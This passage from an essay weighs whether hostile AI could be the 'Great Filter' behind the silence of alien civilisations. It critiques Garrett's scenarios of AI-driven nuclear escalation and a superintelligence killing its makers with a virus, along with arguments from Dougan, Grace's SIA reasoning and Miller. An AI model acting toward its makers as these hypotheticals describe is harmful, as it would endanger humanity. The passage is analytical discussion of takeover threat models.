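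The result depends heavily on the optimistic value of 0.1. As Garrett notes, biologists suggest values many orders of magnitude smaller. If the product were 10<sup>−10</sup>, *N* would be only 0.01 even if each civilisation lasted a billion years, and AI would not be needed to explain why *N* is so low.

Garrett's account of how AI destroys civilisations is also inconsistent. In one version, automated weapons escalate a conflict into nuclear war, which ends both the biological civilisation and its machines. Nothing would then be left to send signals, though RAND's findings on nuclear weapons suggest that our own species would probably survive. In the other version, a superintelligence that doesn't need its makers kills them, perhaps with a virus. Garrett concludes that biological and machine civilisations both perish, but he doesn't explain what would kill such a superintelligence, and he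 grants that machine civilisations would be especially well suited to space travel and could spread throughout the galaxy.

An AI that could kill everyone but not live without them would fill that gap. Dougan (2026), in *The Great Filter hypothesis*, describes a similar outcome with a different cause. He expects falling birth rates to end humanity over several centuries. He argues that we don't see the machines of earlier civilisations colonising the galaxy because machines never become conscious, so they remain tools that stop working once their makers are extinct. But copying and spreading don't seem to require consciousness, since bacteria do both. A shortage of robots or spare parts would better explain why the machines stop.

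*Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) points out that a filter can't explain the silence if it comes after self-copying probes, since the probes could keep spreading without the civilisation that launched them. AIs that killed their makers and then failed could therefore explain the silence only if this usually happened before anyone launched a probe.

*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) accepts that AI is dangerous but argues that it is hard to explain why a civilisation with AI and autonomous industry would send out no probes at all. The paper allows that AI might suppress expansion motivated by prestige but still have reason to send small, quiet probes, which could be common without our having noticed them. *Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos* (2020) goes further and suggests that AI already dominates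 much of space and ignores us. The paper calls this suggestion speculative at best, and AI would not be invisible just because it ignored us.

### How little one silence can show

All these arguments try to explain a single observation, the silence, which we would also expect if life almost never began. The silence can count against AIs that expand visibly, but we can't use it to tell whether AIs fail or life begins so rarely that there was nobody to build them. Hanson himself thinks nearly all of the filter is probably behind us.

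Some people try to infer more from the lack of visible alien civilisations by reasoning about which observers we are likely to be. In *SIA says AI is no big threat*, Grace applies the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), which favours hypotheses with more observers in our situation. Suppose either one civilisation reaches our stage and expands, or a million reach it and all fail to expand. If the two were otherwise equally likely, SIA would make the second a million times more likely. Grace concludes that an AI is unlikely to take over the reachable universe.

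That is no reason to worry less about an AI that kills everyone and then stops. Such an AI is one way a million civilisations could fail, so SIA would make it *more* likely. The conclusion also depends on accepting SIA. Grace notes that under a rival principle, the Self-Sampling Assumption, the answer depends on whether AIs count among the observers we might have been. If they do, we should strongly expect not to precede an expanding AI, and if they don't, we should strongly expect to precede one.

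The economist James Miller's argument in *When two existential risks are better than one* has the same gap. He treats the Great Filter and unfriendly AI as mutually exclusive dangers, and concludes that convincing evidence for both might be better news than convincing evidence for only one, because some of the evidence would have to be misleading. But an AI that killed its makers and then failed could itself be the filter, so evidence for both would not have to conflict.

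Garrett recommends regulating AI and settling other planets. These would be a poor defence if his theory were right, though they may still be good ideas. The Effective Altruism Forum's page *Great Filter* quotes Carl Shulman's point that a plan that many civilisations would think of has presumably already failed many times. If AI has silenced nearly every civilisation before us, we could expect such a plan to work only if we had reason to think we were very unusual in adopting it.
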